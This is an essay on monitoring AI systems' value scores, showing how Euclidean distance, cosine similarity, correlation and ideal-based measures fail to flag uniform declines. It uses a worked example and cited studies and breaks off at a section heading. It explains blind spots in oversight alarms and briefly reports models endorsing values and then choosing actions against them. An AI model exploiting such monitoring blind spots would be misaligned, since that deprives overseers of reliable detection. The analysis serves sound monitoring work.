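# How Distance Metrics over Value Scores Hide Uniform Degradation

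## Turning many value ratings into one alarm

Organisations that run AI systems often rate the systems' outputs on several values, such as honesty, care and fairness. A *value score* is the rating of one output on one value, and the *judge* is the person or model that gives it. A *profile* is the list of scores for one output, or the list of average scores for a batch of outputs. Operators check whether a system has changed by comparing its latest profile with an earlier one, the *baseline*, and set an alarm to go off when the two differ by too much.

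There are four common ways to decide whether two profiles of value scores differ by too much. Euclidean distance treats the profiles as points in space and measures the straight line between them. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between them. Mahalanobis distance adjusts for how much each score normally varies and how the scores vary together. The fourth method sets a separate threshold for each value instead of computing a distance. These methods react quite differently to a *uniform decline*, in which every value score falls at once. It is important to catch this change because it means the system has become worse on every value measured.

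### From scores to a single number

The judge is now often a large language model, because people cannot read everything a deployed system produces. The model receives the system's output and a rubric, a written description of what each score means. In *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) used such a judge to grade advice from 15 language models. They wrote 400 requests for help from people who have fewer options in practice than the law gives them, such as a migrant worker whose employer holds her passport. The judge scored each of the 6,000 replies from 1 to 5 on comprehension of the situation, feasibility of the advice, tone, honesty, physical harm and social harm, which produced 36,000 scores.

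Nobody can monitor 36,000 numbers individually. Iranmanesh and colleagues combined four of the six scores into a weighted average, in which comprehension and feasibility count three times as much as tone and honesty. They left out the harm scores because fluent writing could otherwise offset unsafe advice. Their results support this concern. From Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, the weighted average rises from 3.44 to 3.99, so anyone tracking only that number would miss the slight drop in the average harm score (higher means safer) from 2.95 to 2.86.

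Commercial tools work in much the same way. Microsoft's *Rubric evaluators (preview)* describes a judge that scores each dimension of a response from 1 to 5. The software takes a weighted average, rescales it to between 0 and 1, and by default passes anything at 0.5 or above. Operators can run this continuously on live traffic, and Microsoft also offers alerts for outputs that fall below a quality threshold. One worked example uses six dimensions to score an agent that books restaurant tables. The weights add up to 31, and enforcing the restaurant's rules has a weight of 5. An agent with the lowest possible mark on the rules and full marks on everything else would score 0.87 and pass.

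An average of this kind measures how good the outputs are overall, while a distance from a baseline measures how far they have moved. Distance is appealing largely because a gain on one value does not cancel a loss on another. Comparisons also have a practical advantage when judges' scores are imperfect. Petri, an open-source tool for auditing AI models, has a judge score each transcript on many dimensions so that, as Anthropic puts it, researchers can quickly search and filter for the interesting ones. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, part of the tool's documentation, recommends looking at differences between runs and putting less trust in absolute scores, because judges are not perfectly calibrated from one dimension to the next. This advice holds only while the rubric stays the same. On most of Petri's dimensions a higher score is worse, but on a few it is better, so an operator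 has to reverse some of the scales before doing arithmetic on the whole profile.

Combining many measurements into one number long predates language models. Factories use control charts, which plot a measurement over time with limits drawn above and below its usual value. NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, from the handbook of the US standards institute, distinguishes charts that follow one characteristic of a product from charts that follow a single statistic summarising several. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, applies the method to AI systems. The operator chooses a score to monitor, estimates how it behaves in normal operation, and computes a statistic from the scores so far. The alarm goes off when that statistic first exceeds a chosen limit. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists the same components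 among current techniques: a baseline, configured thresholds, a language model as judge and automatic alerts.

### Ordinary variation, false alarms and power

The right alarm limit depends on how much the scores vary when there is no real degradation. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that a judge model's scores fluctuate with the random seed used to generate its answer. Even the most stable models gave their most frequent score only 70–80% of the time. The rated outputs also vary in quality, since some requests are harder to answer well than others.

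The *variance* measures this variation as roughly the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance and, as NIST's *Measures of Scale* points out, is in the same units as the scores. Suppose three successive batches score 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5 for honesty. The mean is 4.0 and the distances from it are −0.5, 0 and 0.5, whose squares add up to 0.5. Dividing by one less than the number of batches gives a variance of 0.25, so the standard deviation is 0.5 points. A batch half a point below the mean is therefore not unusual for this system.

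*Correlation* measures how two scores vary together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1, plotting one score against the other gives a rising straight line, and at −1 it gives a falling one. At 0, the scores have no straight-line relation. Scores for the same output tend to correlate positively, in part because a judge's overall impression influences each score, which is known as the halo effect.

The *false-alarm rate* is how often an alarm fires when nothing has changed. Control charts conventionally place their limits three standard deviations either side of the mean. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, each measurement from a stable process has a 0.0027 probability of falling outside those limits. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a guide to control charts, gives the equivalent waiting time as about 370 measurements between false alarms, or about two months for a monitor that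 checks one number every four hours. NIST says the probability used to set the limits is arbitrary and depends on how much risk of a pointless investigation management will accept.

*Power* is how often an alarm fires when a given change has happened. For example, an honesty score with a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 might have a lower limit of 2.5, three standard deviations below the mean. If the mean drops to 2.5, about half of new scores will fall below the limit, so the power of a single check is about 50%. The power is lower for a smaller drop.

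Moving the limit trades false alarms against missed problems. Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe a monitor at the US retailer Target, where a language model scores the relevance of product recommendations from 1 to 10. They deployed a version of the model's instructions that flagged fewer items, partly because human reviewers could not keep up with the alerts. On recommendations that people had already labelled, the share of acceptable items flagged by mistake fell only from 12.6% to 11.7%, while the share of poor items caught fell from 75.3% to 58.4%. These rates are for single recommendations, but an alarm for changes over time faces the same trade-off.

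Repetition makes matters worse. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested a monitor that reran an ordinary significance test at every step, as if each test were the only one. It raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing ever changed. Such a monitor would look wonderfully sensitive to anyone who counted only the real changes it caught. A fair comparison between two alarms therefore fixes the same false-alarm rate for both, over the same period, and then compares their power. (Even a sound test can fire because the judge has changed while the system has not, which is a separate difficulty.)

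### A running example

In this invented example, a judge rates a system's outputs on honesty, care, fairness, privacy and autonomy (respect for the user's own choices), each from 1 to 5, where higher is better. The baseline profile is (4.0, 3.6, 3.8, 4.2, 3.4). Even when the system doesn't change, each score varies between profiles with a standard deviation of 0.5.

This system's scores can change in five ways. In an *equal decline*, every score falls by 0.8. In a *proportional decline*, every score drops to 80% of its baseline value. In a *single collapse*, honesty falls by 1.789 and the other scores stay the same. That figure is 0.8 times the square root of five, for a reason explained in the discussion of Euclidean distance. In an *equal improvement*, every score rises by 0.8. In a *compensated fall*, honesty drops by 1.6 while each of the other four scores rises by 0.4.

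| Profile | Honesty | Care | Fairness | Privacy | Autonomy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.000 | 3.600 | 3.800 | 4.200 | 3.400 | 3.800 |
| Equal decline | 3.200 | 2.800 | 3.000 | 3.400 | 2.600 | 3.000 |
| Proportional decline | 3.200 | 2.880 | 3.040 | 3.360 | 2.720 | 3.040 |
| Single collapse | 2.211 | 3.600 | 3.800 | 4.200 | 3.400 | 3.442 |
| Equal improvement | 4.800 | 4.400 | 4.600 | 5.000 | 4.200 | 4.600 |
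| Compensated fall | 2.400 | 4.000 | 4.200 | 4.600 | 3.800 | 3.800 |

The compensated fall leaves the average unchanged, although honesty has lost 1.6 points. The equal decline lowers the average to 3.0, which Microsoft's method, with equal weights, would convert to 0.6, still a pass under the default setting. Because a pass mark doesn't compare a system with its baseline, the system can get a good deal worse and still pass.

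The equal and proportional declines are different changes, although no score in the table differs between them by more than 0.12. An equal decline subtracts the same constant from every score, so *x* = *b* − *c*, where *b* is the baseline score and *x* is the new one. This preserves the differences between scores. Privacy stays 0.8 points above autonomy, while the ratio between them rises from about 1.24 to about 1.31. A proportional decline multiplies every score by the same factor, so *x* = *kb* with *k* below one. This preserves the ratio at about 1.24, but the gap between privacy and autonomy shrinks from 0.8 to 0.64.

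The distinction between equal and proportional decline also depends on where the scale starts. Subtracting one point from every rating, so that the scale runs from 0 to 4, leaves the equal decline at 0.8. The proportional decline is no longer proportional, because privacy now keeps about 74% of its baseline score and autonomy about 72%. A formula that depends on ratios can therefore give a different result when the rubric is renumbered, while one that depends on differences will not. So a proof or experiment about one kind of uniform decline does not automatically apply to the other, however similar the two profiles look.

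### Four ways for an alarm to fail

An alarm can miss a change because its number does not move. The composite in *HearsayBench* leaves out harm, so advice could become far more dangerous without shifting the composite, provided the other four scores held steady. Tightening the alarm's limit would not catch this change. The operator has to add the missing information or monitor it separately, as Iranmanesh and colleagues do.

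The number can move in the same way for very different changes. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents a monitor for calibration, the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. It fires on any shift, so improved calibration may also set it off. The paper suggests inspecting a histogram after the alarm to see whether calibration improved or worsened. This is workable if somebody checks the histogram and the alarm doesn't trigger an automatic response. Nesen and colleagues use separate alerts for falls and rises. A fall of 1.5 points in the average relevance score triggers a warning, and a rise of 2.0 points triggers a "suspicious rise" alert. They think such a rise is more likely to come from a data problem than from real improvement.

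A third possibility is that the formula gives the change too little weight. In Microsoft's restaurant example, clarity of communication has a weight of 2 out of 31. If an otherwise perfect agent's clarity score fell from 5 to 1, its overall score would drop only from 1.00 to 0.95. The same fall in recognising what the customer wants, which has a weight of 9, would lower the overall score to 0.77. The low weight may be deliberate, but it becomes a failure when the change matters more than the weight implies. A stricter limit could then catch the change, but it would also raise more false alarms from the other dimensions.

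Finally, an alarm can miss a change by splitting it into parts that are each too small to notice. Nesen and colleagues guard against this when relevance erodes slowly and no single run looks bad enough to trigger a warning. They compare the average of the last 7 days with that of the last 30, so that small losses can add up before they are checked against a limit. A change can also be split across values, and then the losses have to be added up across the profile.

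## Euclidean distance measures the size of a change, not its direction

Euclidean distance adds up changes across a profile. To compute it, subtract each baseline score from the new score, square the differences, add the squares and take the square root. If *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the changes in *n* value scores, the distance is

*D* = √(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*ₙ²)

In the equal decline of the running example, each of the five scores falls by 0.8. Each squared difference is 0.64 and their sum is 3.2, so the distance is √3.2, or about 1.789. In the single collapse, only honesty falls, by 1.789, so the distance is the same. The example uses 1.789 because it is approximately 0.8 × √5, the fall in one score that gives the same distance as a fall of 0.8 in each of five.

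The equal improvement also has a distance of 1.789, because 0.8 and −0.8 have the same square. The compensated fall has the same distance, with honesty contributing 2.56 to the sum of squares and the four rising scores contributing 0.16 each. The proportional decline has a distance of 1.704.

An alarm set at 1.7 would therefore fire for all five changes, and an alarm set at 1.8 would fire for none. Euclidean distance registers a uniform decline but gives the same reading for an improvement of the same size. An alarm that automatically restored the previous version of the system would undo improvements as well as declines.

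The ends of the rating scale give some information about direction. A perfect profile of five 5s is 2.76 from the baseline, and the worst profile, five 1s, is 6.29 away. Any profile more than 2.76 from the baseline must therefore have at least one score below its baseline value. A smaller distance could come from an improvement, a decline or a mixture.

### Level, spread and pattern

Psychologists met this problem when they compared people's test results. From 1935, some of them used Q-technique, which correlates people rather than tests. Many collected their data with a Q-sort, in which each person sorts statements into categories of fixed size. *The Comparative Efficiency of Three Test Designs for Measuring Similarity Between Persons* (Warrington, 1953) describes a version with 60 statements and eight categories, which must hold 1, 3, 10, 16, 16, 10, 3 and 1 statements. Everyone's scores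 therefore have the same average and variance. Warrington reports Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser's warning that this could discard real information about how people differ.

A judge that had to divide a fixed number of points among honesty, care, fairness, privacy and autonomy would create the same problem. Its scores could show that honesty had worsened relative to care, but not that both had worsened.

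In 1949, Raymond Cattell proposed that a profile contains three kinds of information: its level, scatter and shape. Cronbach and Gleser published their own analysis in a 1952 technical report, *Similarity between persons and related problems of profile analysis*, and a 1953 article. According to *Some New Measures of Profile Dissimilarity* (Budescu, 1980), the article showed how the distance between two profiles is related to their correlation. This relation makes it possible to split the squared distance into separate parts for level, scatter and shape.

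Level is the average of the scores. Spread is defined here as the square root of the summed squared deviations from that average. Pattern is the arrangement of high and low scores, and the correlation between two profiles measures how well their patterns agree. Davenport and Davison use "pattern" more broadly in *Quantification of Profiles*, to mean all the deviations from the average, so it includes spread.

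The baseline profile has level *L* and spread *S*, the new profile has level *L*′ and spread *S*′, and the correlation between the two profiles is *r*. Each baseline score is *L* plus a deviation *v*, and each new score is *L*′ plus a deviation *u*. The change in a score is therefore (*L*′ − *L*) + (*u* − *v*).

Squaring this change and adding over all *n* scores gives three sums. The first is *n*(*L*′ − *L*)². The second contains the sum of (*u* − *v*), which is zero because deviations from an average always cancel. The third is the sum of (*u* − *v*)², which expands to *S*′² + *S*² − 2*rSS*′. Rearranging it gives the full decomposition:

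*D*² = *n*(*L*′ − *L*)² + (*S*′ − *S*)² + 2*SS*′(1 − *r*)

The three terms are the contributions of level, spread and pattern. The baseline has a level of 3.8 and a spread of 0.632. The five changes divide among the three terms as follows.

| Change | Distance | Squared distance | Level | Spread | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal decline | 1.789 | 3.200 | 3.200 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional decline | 1.704 | 2.904 | 2.888 | 0.016 | 0 |
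| Single collapse | 1.789 | 3.200 | 0.640 | 0.749 | 1.811 |
| Equal improvement | 1.789 | 3.200 | 3.200 | 0 | 0 |
| Compensated fall | 1.789 | 3.200 | 0 | 1.083 | 2.117 |

The level term accounts for all of the equal decline but only a fifth of the single collapse. An operator who records the three terms can therefore tell a broad change from a narrow one, which they can't do from the total distance alone. The terms still don't distinguish the equal decline from the equal improvement, because the level term is squared too. To distinguish them, the operator needs the sign of *L*′ − *L*, which is negative for the decline (−0.8) and positive for the improvement (+0.8). Recording the sign requires no extra calculation, because the operator already computes *L*′ − *L* before squaring it.

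Much of the research on profiles has treated level as the less interesting part. Carlier, Karch and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Measures for Assessing Profile Similarity in Dyads*, note that researchers have often regarded shape as the most important kind of similarity. Davenport and Davison's study of school mathematics shows why. Two of the students they describe each earned three units of credit in mathematics, but one took standard and advanced courses while the other took basic, standard and unified ones (unified courses combine algebra and geometry). In their final year they scored 66.3 and 45.4 on the same test. The number of courses, which corresponds to level, doesn't distinguish them at all. (They already scored 71.6 and 42.0 in eighth grade, so the courses did not create the whole gap.)

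Level can also be misleading when it reflects the person giving the ratings. Hamer and Cunningham (1981), in *Cluster Analyzing Profile Data Confounded with Interrater Differences*, compared 50 jobs that different analysts had rated, usually one analyst per job. Some analysts may have scored high or used more of the scale, which would make similar jobs look far apart. They tested seven similarity measures against the combined judgement of seven people who had read job descriptions. Squared Euclidean distance agreed least with that judgement, with a correlation of 0.235. Ordinary correlation and cosine similarity, which largely or wholly ignore level, both reached at least 0.70.

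A uniform decline consists almost entirely of a difference in level, so Hamer and Cunningham's result doesn't make cosine similarity the better alarm. They wanted to group similar jobs, and for that purpose a difference in level was mostly a nuisance. Their result does mean that a large level term could come from a stricter judge rather than a worse system, and the operator can't tell which from the formula.

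### Noise, scales and weights

Squaring makes every random difference between two profiles positive, so ordinary variation adds up across the scores instead of cancelling. If each of *n* scores varies independently with standard deviation σ around a fixed baseline, the expected squared distance is *n*σ². In the running example that is 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, or a distance of about 1.12. If the baseline is a single batch with the same noise, the expected squared distance doubles.

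With twenty values and the same noise, the typical distance would be about 2.24 even if the system had not changed. That is larger than the distance the equal decline produces in the five-value profile. An operator who adds values to the rubric must therefore raise the alarm limit, or false alarms will become more frequent.

Suppose the noise is independent and normally distributed, and the operator accepts the false-alarm rate of a conventional control chart, 0.27% per check. With five values, the distance limit must be about 2.13. The alarm then has about a 43% chance of detecting the equal decline, and exactly the same chance of detecting the single collapse, the equal improvement or the compensated fall.

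With twenty values, the limit rises to about 3.2. If honesty alone falls by 1.789, power drops to about 16%, because the nineteen unchanged scores add only noise. If all twenty scores fall by 0.8, power rises to about 98%. A longer list of values therefore helps Euclidean distance detect a uniform decline, but it helps just as much with a uniform improvement. These figures would change if the scores tended to rise and fall together, as ratings of the same output usually do.

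Adding more values to a distance can make it look like a better measurement than it is. Edwards (1994), in *Regression Analysis as an Alternative to Difference Scores*, considers ten squared differences, each with a reliability of 0.50. (Reliability is the share of a measure's variance that comes from real differences instead of error.) If they correlate at 0.10 with one another, their total has a reliability of 0.74. Edwards doubts that this number means much when the dimensions have little in common. One study he cites combined aggressiveness, risk taking, precision and social responsibility, and it is hard to name a single quality that such a total would measure. Similarly, a distance that combines privacy with care may be quite repeatable, but an operator can't tell from a distance of 1.8 which values changed or whether they rose or fell.

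Unequal scales cause a more practical problem. Carlier and colleagues warn that wide scales and large variances inflate measures that use squares. Suppose the operator converts honesty to a scale from 0 to 100 and leaves the other four values on a scale from 1 to 5. A fall of 0.8 in honesty becomes a fall of 20 points, which squares to 400. A fall of 0.8 in each of the other four scores adds only 2.56 in total, so honesty makes up more than 99% of the squared distance. The other four scores could fall to their minimum and hardly affect the alarm.

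Dividing each change by that score's ordinary standard deviation removes the units and prevents this. In the running example, every standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles all the distances. If the operator also wants some values to count more than others, the effect of the weights depends on where they enter the formula. Microsoft's restaurant rubric, for example, gives one dimension a weight of 9 and another a weight of 2. Multiplying the squared changes by these weights makes the first dimension count 4.5 times as much as the second, while multiplying the scores by them before squaring makes it count about 20 times as much. With either method, the distance still doesn't show direction, because a rise and a fall of the same size in a given score add the same amount to it.

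### Absolute and signed changes in studies of AI values

Manhattan distance adds the absolute sizes of the changes without squaring them. The equal decline has a Manhattan distance of 4.0 and the single collapse only 1.789, so this measure does separate a broad fall from a narrow one. But the equal improvement also has a distance of 4.0, because taking an absolute value discards the sign just as squaring does.

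Most other formulas built on differences share this limitation. Carlier and colleagues collected 88 measures of similarity, discarded the redundant or unsuitable ones, and applied the remaining 43 to five sets of emotion ratings. They then grouped the measures that gave similar results. Euclidean and Manhattan distance were in the same group of 16, all of which depend on differences between paired scores and respond to level, spread and pattern together.

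In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) used Manhattan distance to compare what language models say about values with the actions they choose. They asked each model how much it agreed with 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 scenarios that combined 12 countries with 11 topics. They then had it choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. The distance for each value was the absolute difference between the two responses, after averaging over eight versions of the prompt.

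The researchers also reduced each response to "agree" or "disagree" and counted the mismatches in each direction. GPT-4o-mini had 1,144 mismatches in 7,392 comparisons and Claude Sonnet 4 had 1,106, nearly the same total, but the directions were very different. Claude Sonnet 4 endorsed a value and then chose the action against it 903 times, and rejected a value and then acted on it 203 times. For GPT-4o-mini, those counts were 415 and 729. Someone who wants to know whether a model acts on the values it professes would worry far more about the first kind of mismatch. The absolute difference treats both kinds alike, and so does the ranking of values by distance that Shen and colleagues derive from it.

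In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used a signed measure to study how training changes the positions that language models take on 11 topics, including immigration and climate change. At several points in training, they collected five answers to each of 550 questions, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. Their "drift magnitude" for each position is the later average probability minus the earlier one, so despite its name, it is negative when the average probability falls.

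Euclidean distance would have hidden a difference in direction in Bhatia and colleagues' results for immigration. They trained a model on the same set of AI-generated preference ratings with two different algorithms, PPO and DPO. With PPO, support rose by 0.11, neutrality fell by 0.10 and opposition did not change. With DPO, support rose by 0.02, neutrality fell by 0.12 and opposition rose by 0.10. The Euclidean distances are almost the same, at 0.15 and 0.16, even though the PPO model moved from neutrality towards support and the DPO model moved mostly towards opposition. Both changes are small, and Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage of training does little to change a model's values when it uses standard data.

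Signed changes would not reveal a uniform decline in this study, though, because the three probabilities must add up to one. If one falls, another has to rise, and the average is always a third. The Q-sort also fixes the average in advance. An operator who wants to detect general deterioration needs separate ratings that can all fall at once.

There is also one signed change per value, while an alarm needs a single number. Adding the changes gives −4.0 for the equal decline and +4.0 for the equal improvement, which Euclidean distance can't distinguish. But the sum is zero for the compensated fall, even though honesty lost 1.6 points. *A comparison between different ways to assess demands-abilities fit in higher education* describes the same choice in research on how well people suit their surroundings. A plain difference distinguishes too much from too little, whereas squared and absolute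 differences measure only how close people and their surroundings are to a perfect match.

### Measuring from an ideal

The operator can also recover direction by measuring each profile's Euclidean distance from the best possible profile, (5, 5, 5, 5, 5), and comparing it with the baseline's. A larger distance then generally means a worse system.

This is the idea behind TOPSIS (Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution), a method for ranking options on several criteria that Ching-Lai Hwang and Kwangsun Yoon introduced in 1981. The user puts the criteria on a common scale, weights them, and builds an ideal option from the best value on each criterion and an anti-ideal option from the worst. The method then computes each option's Euclidean distance from both. An option's score, called closeness, is its distance from the anti-ideal divided by the sum of the two distances,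 so it runs from 0 at the anti-ideal to 1 at the ideal.

TOPSIS usually takes the best and worst values from the options being compared, so adding an option can change the scores of all the others. Monitoring requires scores that stay comparable over time, so the table below uses the fixed ends of the rating scale instead, with equal weights.

| Profile | Distance from baseline | Distance from ideal | Closeness |
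|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 2.76 | 0.70 |
| Equal decline | 1.79 | 4.52 | 0.50 |
| Proportional decline | 1.70 | 4.41 | 0.51 |
| Single collapse | 1.79 | 3.79 | 0.60 |
| Equal improvement | 1.79 | 1.10 | 0.88 |
| Compensated fall | 1.79 | 3.16 | 0.67 |

The four changes that were all 1.79 from the baseline now have four different distances from the ideal, and the improvement is on the opposite side of the baseline from the declines. With the same independent noise and false-alarm rate as before, an alarm that fires when the distance from the ideal becomes too large detects the equal decline about 75% of the time, up from 43%. It almost never fires for the equal improvement.

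However, the power to detect the collapse of a single value falls from 43% to about 22%, because losing 1.789 points on one value adds less to the distance from the ideal than losing 0.8 points on all five. An operator equally worried about both kinds of change would need a second alarm for individual values.

Measuring from an ideal also lets gains offset losses again, and preventing that was the main reason to prefer a distance over an average. Honesty could fall from 4.0 to 2.4 without changing the distance if the other four scores rose to about 4.54. Budescu points out more generally that infinitely many profiles lie at the same distance from any given profile, whatever their shape. Moving the reference point changes which profiles an alarm fails to distinguish, but there will always be some.

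Measuring distance from the ideal also introduces weights that nobody chose. A fall of 0.8 in privacy, from 4.2 to 3.4, adds 1.92 to the squared distance. The same fall in autonomy, from 3.4 to 2.6, adds 3.20, because autonomy started farther from the ideal score of 5. This weighting may suit an operator who cares most about the system's weakest points, but it would not suit one who regards privacy as the system's most important strength.

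The ideal also has to lie at the edge of what is possible. Suppose the operator chooses a more realistic target, 0.4 points above the baseline on every value. The baseline and the equal improvement are then both 0.89 from the target, because the improvement overshoots it by 0.4 on every value. Budescu describes personnel tests that compare an applicant's profile with that of a group of superior employees. With a plain distance, an applicant who beats those employees on every test could look as unsuitable as one who falls equally short.

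For some values, too much may be as bad as too little. For example, an assistant can defer to a user's choices so completely that it never mentions a serious risk. Whether overshooting matters, and whether it matters equally for every value, are empirical questions, and Edwards objects that using squared differences assumes the answers. He proposes keeping the two sets of scores separate and using regression to estimate how each relates to an outcome. When he dropped the restrictions that difference scores impose in his research on actual and desired job attributes, the scores explained nearly three times as much of the variation in job satisfaction, on average. The method needs large samples and an outcome to predict, such as user complaints or confirmed cases of harm. An operator with such records could use them to check whether the formula should include the chosen ideal.

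## Cosine similarity cannot see a proportional decline

Euclidean distance is the same for a uniform decline and a uniform improvement of equal size. Cosine similarity barely changes in either case, because it depends only on the directions of the two profiles, not their lengths.

Each profile can be drawn as an arrow from the point where every score is zero. The length of the arrow is the square root of the sum of the squared scores, written |*b*| for the baseline and |*x*| for the new profile. The dot product, *b*·*x*, is the sum of each baseline score times the matching new score. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths:

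cos(*b*, *x*) = *b*·*x* / (|*b*| |*x*|)

The result is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Subtracting the cosine from 1 gives the cosine distance, which grows as the angle widens.

Multiplying every score in the new profile *x* by a positive number *k* multiplies both the dot product *b*·*x* and the length |*x*| by *k*, so *k* cancels and the cosine stays the same. In a proportional decline, the new profile is *kb*, so its cosine with the baseline *b* is 1 whatever the size of the decline. If every score in the running example fell to 30% of its baseline value, all five would lie between 1.02 and 1.26, almost at the bottom of the scale, but the cosine distance would still be 0.

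An equal decline changes the angle only slightly. When every score falls by 0.8, the dot product is 57.4 and the two lengths are 8.521 and 6.738, which gives a cosine distance of about 0.0002. The single collapse is the same Euclidean distance from the baseline, but its cosine distance is 0.0205, about a hundred times as large.

### Why an equal decline barely registers

Any change to a profile has a part that runs along the baseline arrow and a part at right angles to it. Let *a* be the part along the arrow (negative if the profile gets shorter) and *e* the size of the part at right angles. The new arrow then reaches |*b*| + *a* in the baseline's direction and *e* to the side, so the tangent of the angle between the arrows is *e*/(|*b*| + *a*). For small angles, this gives

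1 − cos(*b*, *x*) ≈ *e*² / 2(|*b*| + *a*)²

If *e* is zero, the cosine distance is also zero for any *a* that doesn't shrink the profile to zero or reverse it. The next table shows how much of each squared change in the running example is perpendicular to the baseline.

| Change | Share at right angles | Angle | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal decline | 0.6% | 1.1° | 0.0002 |
| Proportional decline | 0% | 0° | 0 |
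| Single collapse | 78% | 11.6° | 0.0205 |
| Equal improvement | 0.6% | 0.7° | 0.0001 |
| Compensated fall | 99.9% | 11.9° | 0.0216 |

The share is so small for the equal decline because the baseline is nearly flat. An equal decline moves a profile parallel to the line on which all five scores are equal, and the baseline arrow points almost along that line. With *n* scores, level *L* and spread *S*, the squared length of the baseline is *nL*² + *S*², and the share of an equal decline at right angles to it is

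*S*² / (*nL*² + *S*²)

Here that is 0.4/72.6, or about 0.6%. If all the baseline scores were the same, *S* would be zero and the equal decline would be proportional.

An equal drop in every score is easier to detect when the baseline is more uneven. The profile (5, 2, 5, 2, 5) also averages 3.8, but lowering every score by 0.8 would give a cosine distance of 0.0037, about 19 times as large as before. That is still less than a fifth of the distance for the single collapse in the running example.

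Ordinary variation easily hides distances this small. If each score varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, an unchanged system has an average cosine distance from the baseline of about 0.007, roughly 35 times the distance the equal decline produces. For a false-alarm rate of 0.27%, the operator must set the limit at about 0.028. The alarm then detects the single collapse about 44% of the time, about as often as Euclidean distance does. It detects the equal decline only about 4% of the time, compared with 43% for Euclidean distance. Even that 4% comes mostly from noise, because the same random variation changes the direction of a shorter score vector more.

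### The rating scale limits the cosine

On a scale from 1 to 5, cosine similarity can't fall below 5/13, or about 0.385. If *b* is a baseline score and *x* is the matching new score, neither can be more than five times the other, so 5*b* − *x* and 5*x* − *b* are both at least zero, and so is their product. Expanding that product gives 26*bx* ≥ 5(*b*² + *x*²).

Summing this over all the values gives 26(*b*·*x*) ≥ 5(|*b*|² + |*x*|²). The sum of two squares is always at least twice the product of the two numbers, so the right-hand side is at least 10|*b*||*x*|. Dividing both sides by 26|*b*||*x*| shows that the cosine is at least 10/26, or 5/13. The profiles (1, 5) and (5, 1) reach this minimum.

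The minimum for a particular baseline can be much higher. In the running example, the lowest possible cosine is 0.71, for a profile with a 5 for autonomy and a 1 for everything else. An alarm set to fire below 0.7 would therefore never fire. The worst possible profile, five 1s, and the best, five 5s, both have a cosine of 0.997 with the baseline, because one is a multiple of the other.

An operator might choose a limit like 0.7 because it seems reasonable for text embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent text. Tozzi (2026) notes in *Fubini Study geometry of representation drift in high dimensional data* that Euclidean and cosine distances are the common ways to measure how such internal representations change. But embeddings can contain negative numbers, so their cosines can range much more widely than those of value profiles. The length of an embedding also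 often means little to someone comparing texts, whereas the length of a value profile largely reflects how good the outputs are.

Renumbering the scale also changes the cosine distance, even though the outputs and the judge's opinion of them stay the same. If the operator subtracts 3 from every rating, the scale runs from −2 to 2, with a neutral rating at zero. The cosine distance for the equal decline then rises from 0.0002 to 0.667, which is more than the 0.468 for the single collapse.

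Even with zero in the middle of the scale, cosine distance can't detect a change that moves every score the same fraction of the way towards neutral. If every score moved halfway, the average on the original scale would fall from 3.8 to 3.4 and the cosine distance would be 0.

### Pearson correlation ignores both kinds of decline

Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity of two profiles after subtracting each profile's average from its scores. Subtracting the average cancels any constant added to every score, and dividing by the vector lengths cancels any positive multiplier. The correlation between the baseline and the new profile is therefore exactly 1 after an equal decline, a proportional decline or any combination of the two.

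Renumbering the scale doesn't change the correlation, which is an advantage over cosine similarity. But correlation is erratic when the baseline is nearly flat, because the differences between the scores are no bigger than the noise. In the running example, with independent noise of 0.5 points, about one in ten profiles from an unchanged system would correlate negatively with the baseline. Allik and colleagues (2015), in *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?*, describe the extreme case. If someone has the same score on every trait, their profile has no variation to correlate, so the agreement between two judges comes out as zero even if their ratings are nearly identical.

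Psychologists have developed other measures of agreement between profiles, partly because correlation ignores level. In *A note on some measures of profile agreement*, McCrae (2008) compared Pearson correlation with three alternatives: coefficients proposed by Cattell in 1949 and McCrae in 1993, and the double-entry intraclass correlation. The last enters each pair of scores twice, once in each order, and correlates the two columns. Both columns then have the same average, so a difference in level between the profiles lowers the correlation.

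| Change | Pearson correlation | Double-entry intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal decline | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| Proportional decline | 1.00 | −0.38 |
| Single collapse | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| Equal improvement | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| Compensated fall | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The intraclass correlation does fall when scores decline uniformly, and in this example it is lower for the two uniform declines than for the single collapse. However, it is the same for the equal decline and the equal improvement.

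McCrae tested the four measures on personality questionnaires that people filled in about themselves and that others filled in about them. A good measure should show higher agreement when both questionnaires describe the same person than when they describe different people. For profiles of broad personality factors, McCrae's coefficient and the intraclass correlation performed about equally well, and both beat Cattell's. For profiles of narrower traits, the intraclass correlation performed best. Pearson correlation did better than McCrae had expected.

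Allik and colleagues cite this result as one reason for using Pearson correlation in their study of 4,115 people and their acquaintances. They also count it as an advantage that two profiles correlate perfectly when one is a shifted or stretched version of the other.

That is reasonable when the aim is to recognise a person. But as with Hamer and Cunningham's grouping of jobs, a measure that matches profiles well isn't necessarily good at detecting decline.

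### How SAFi measures drift

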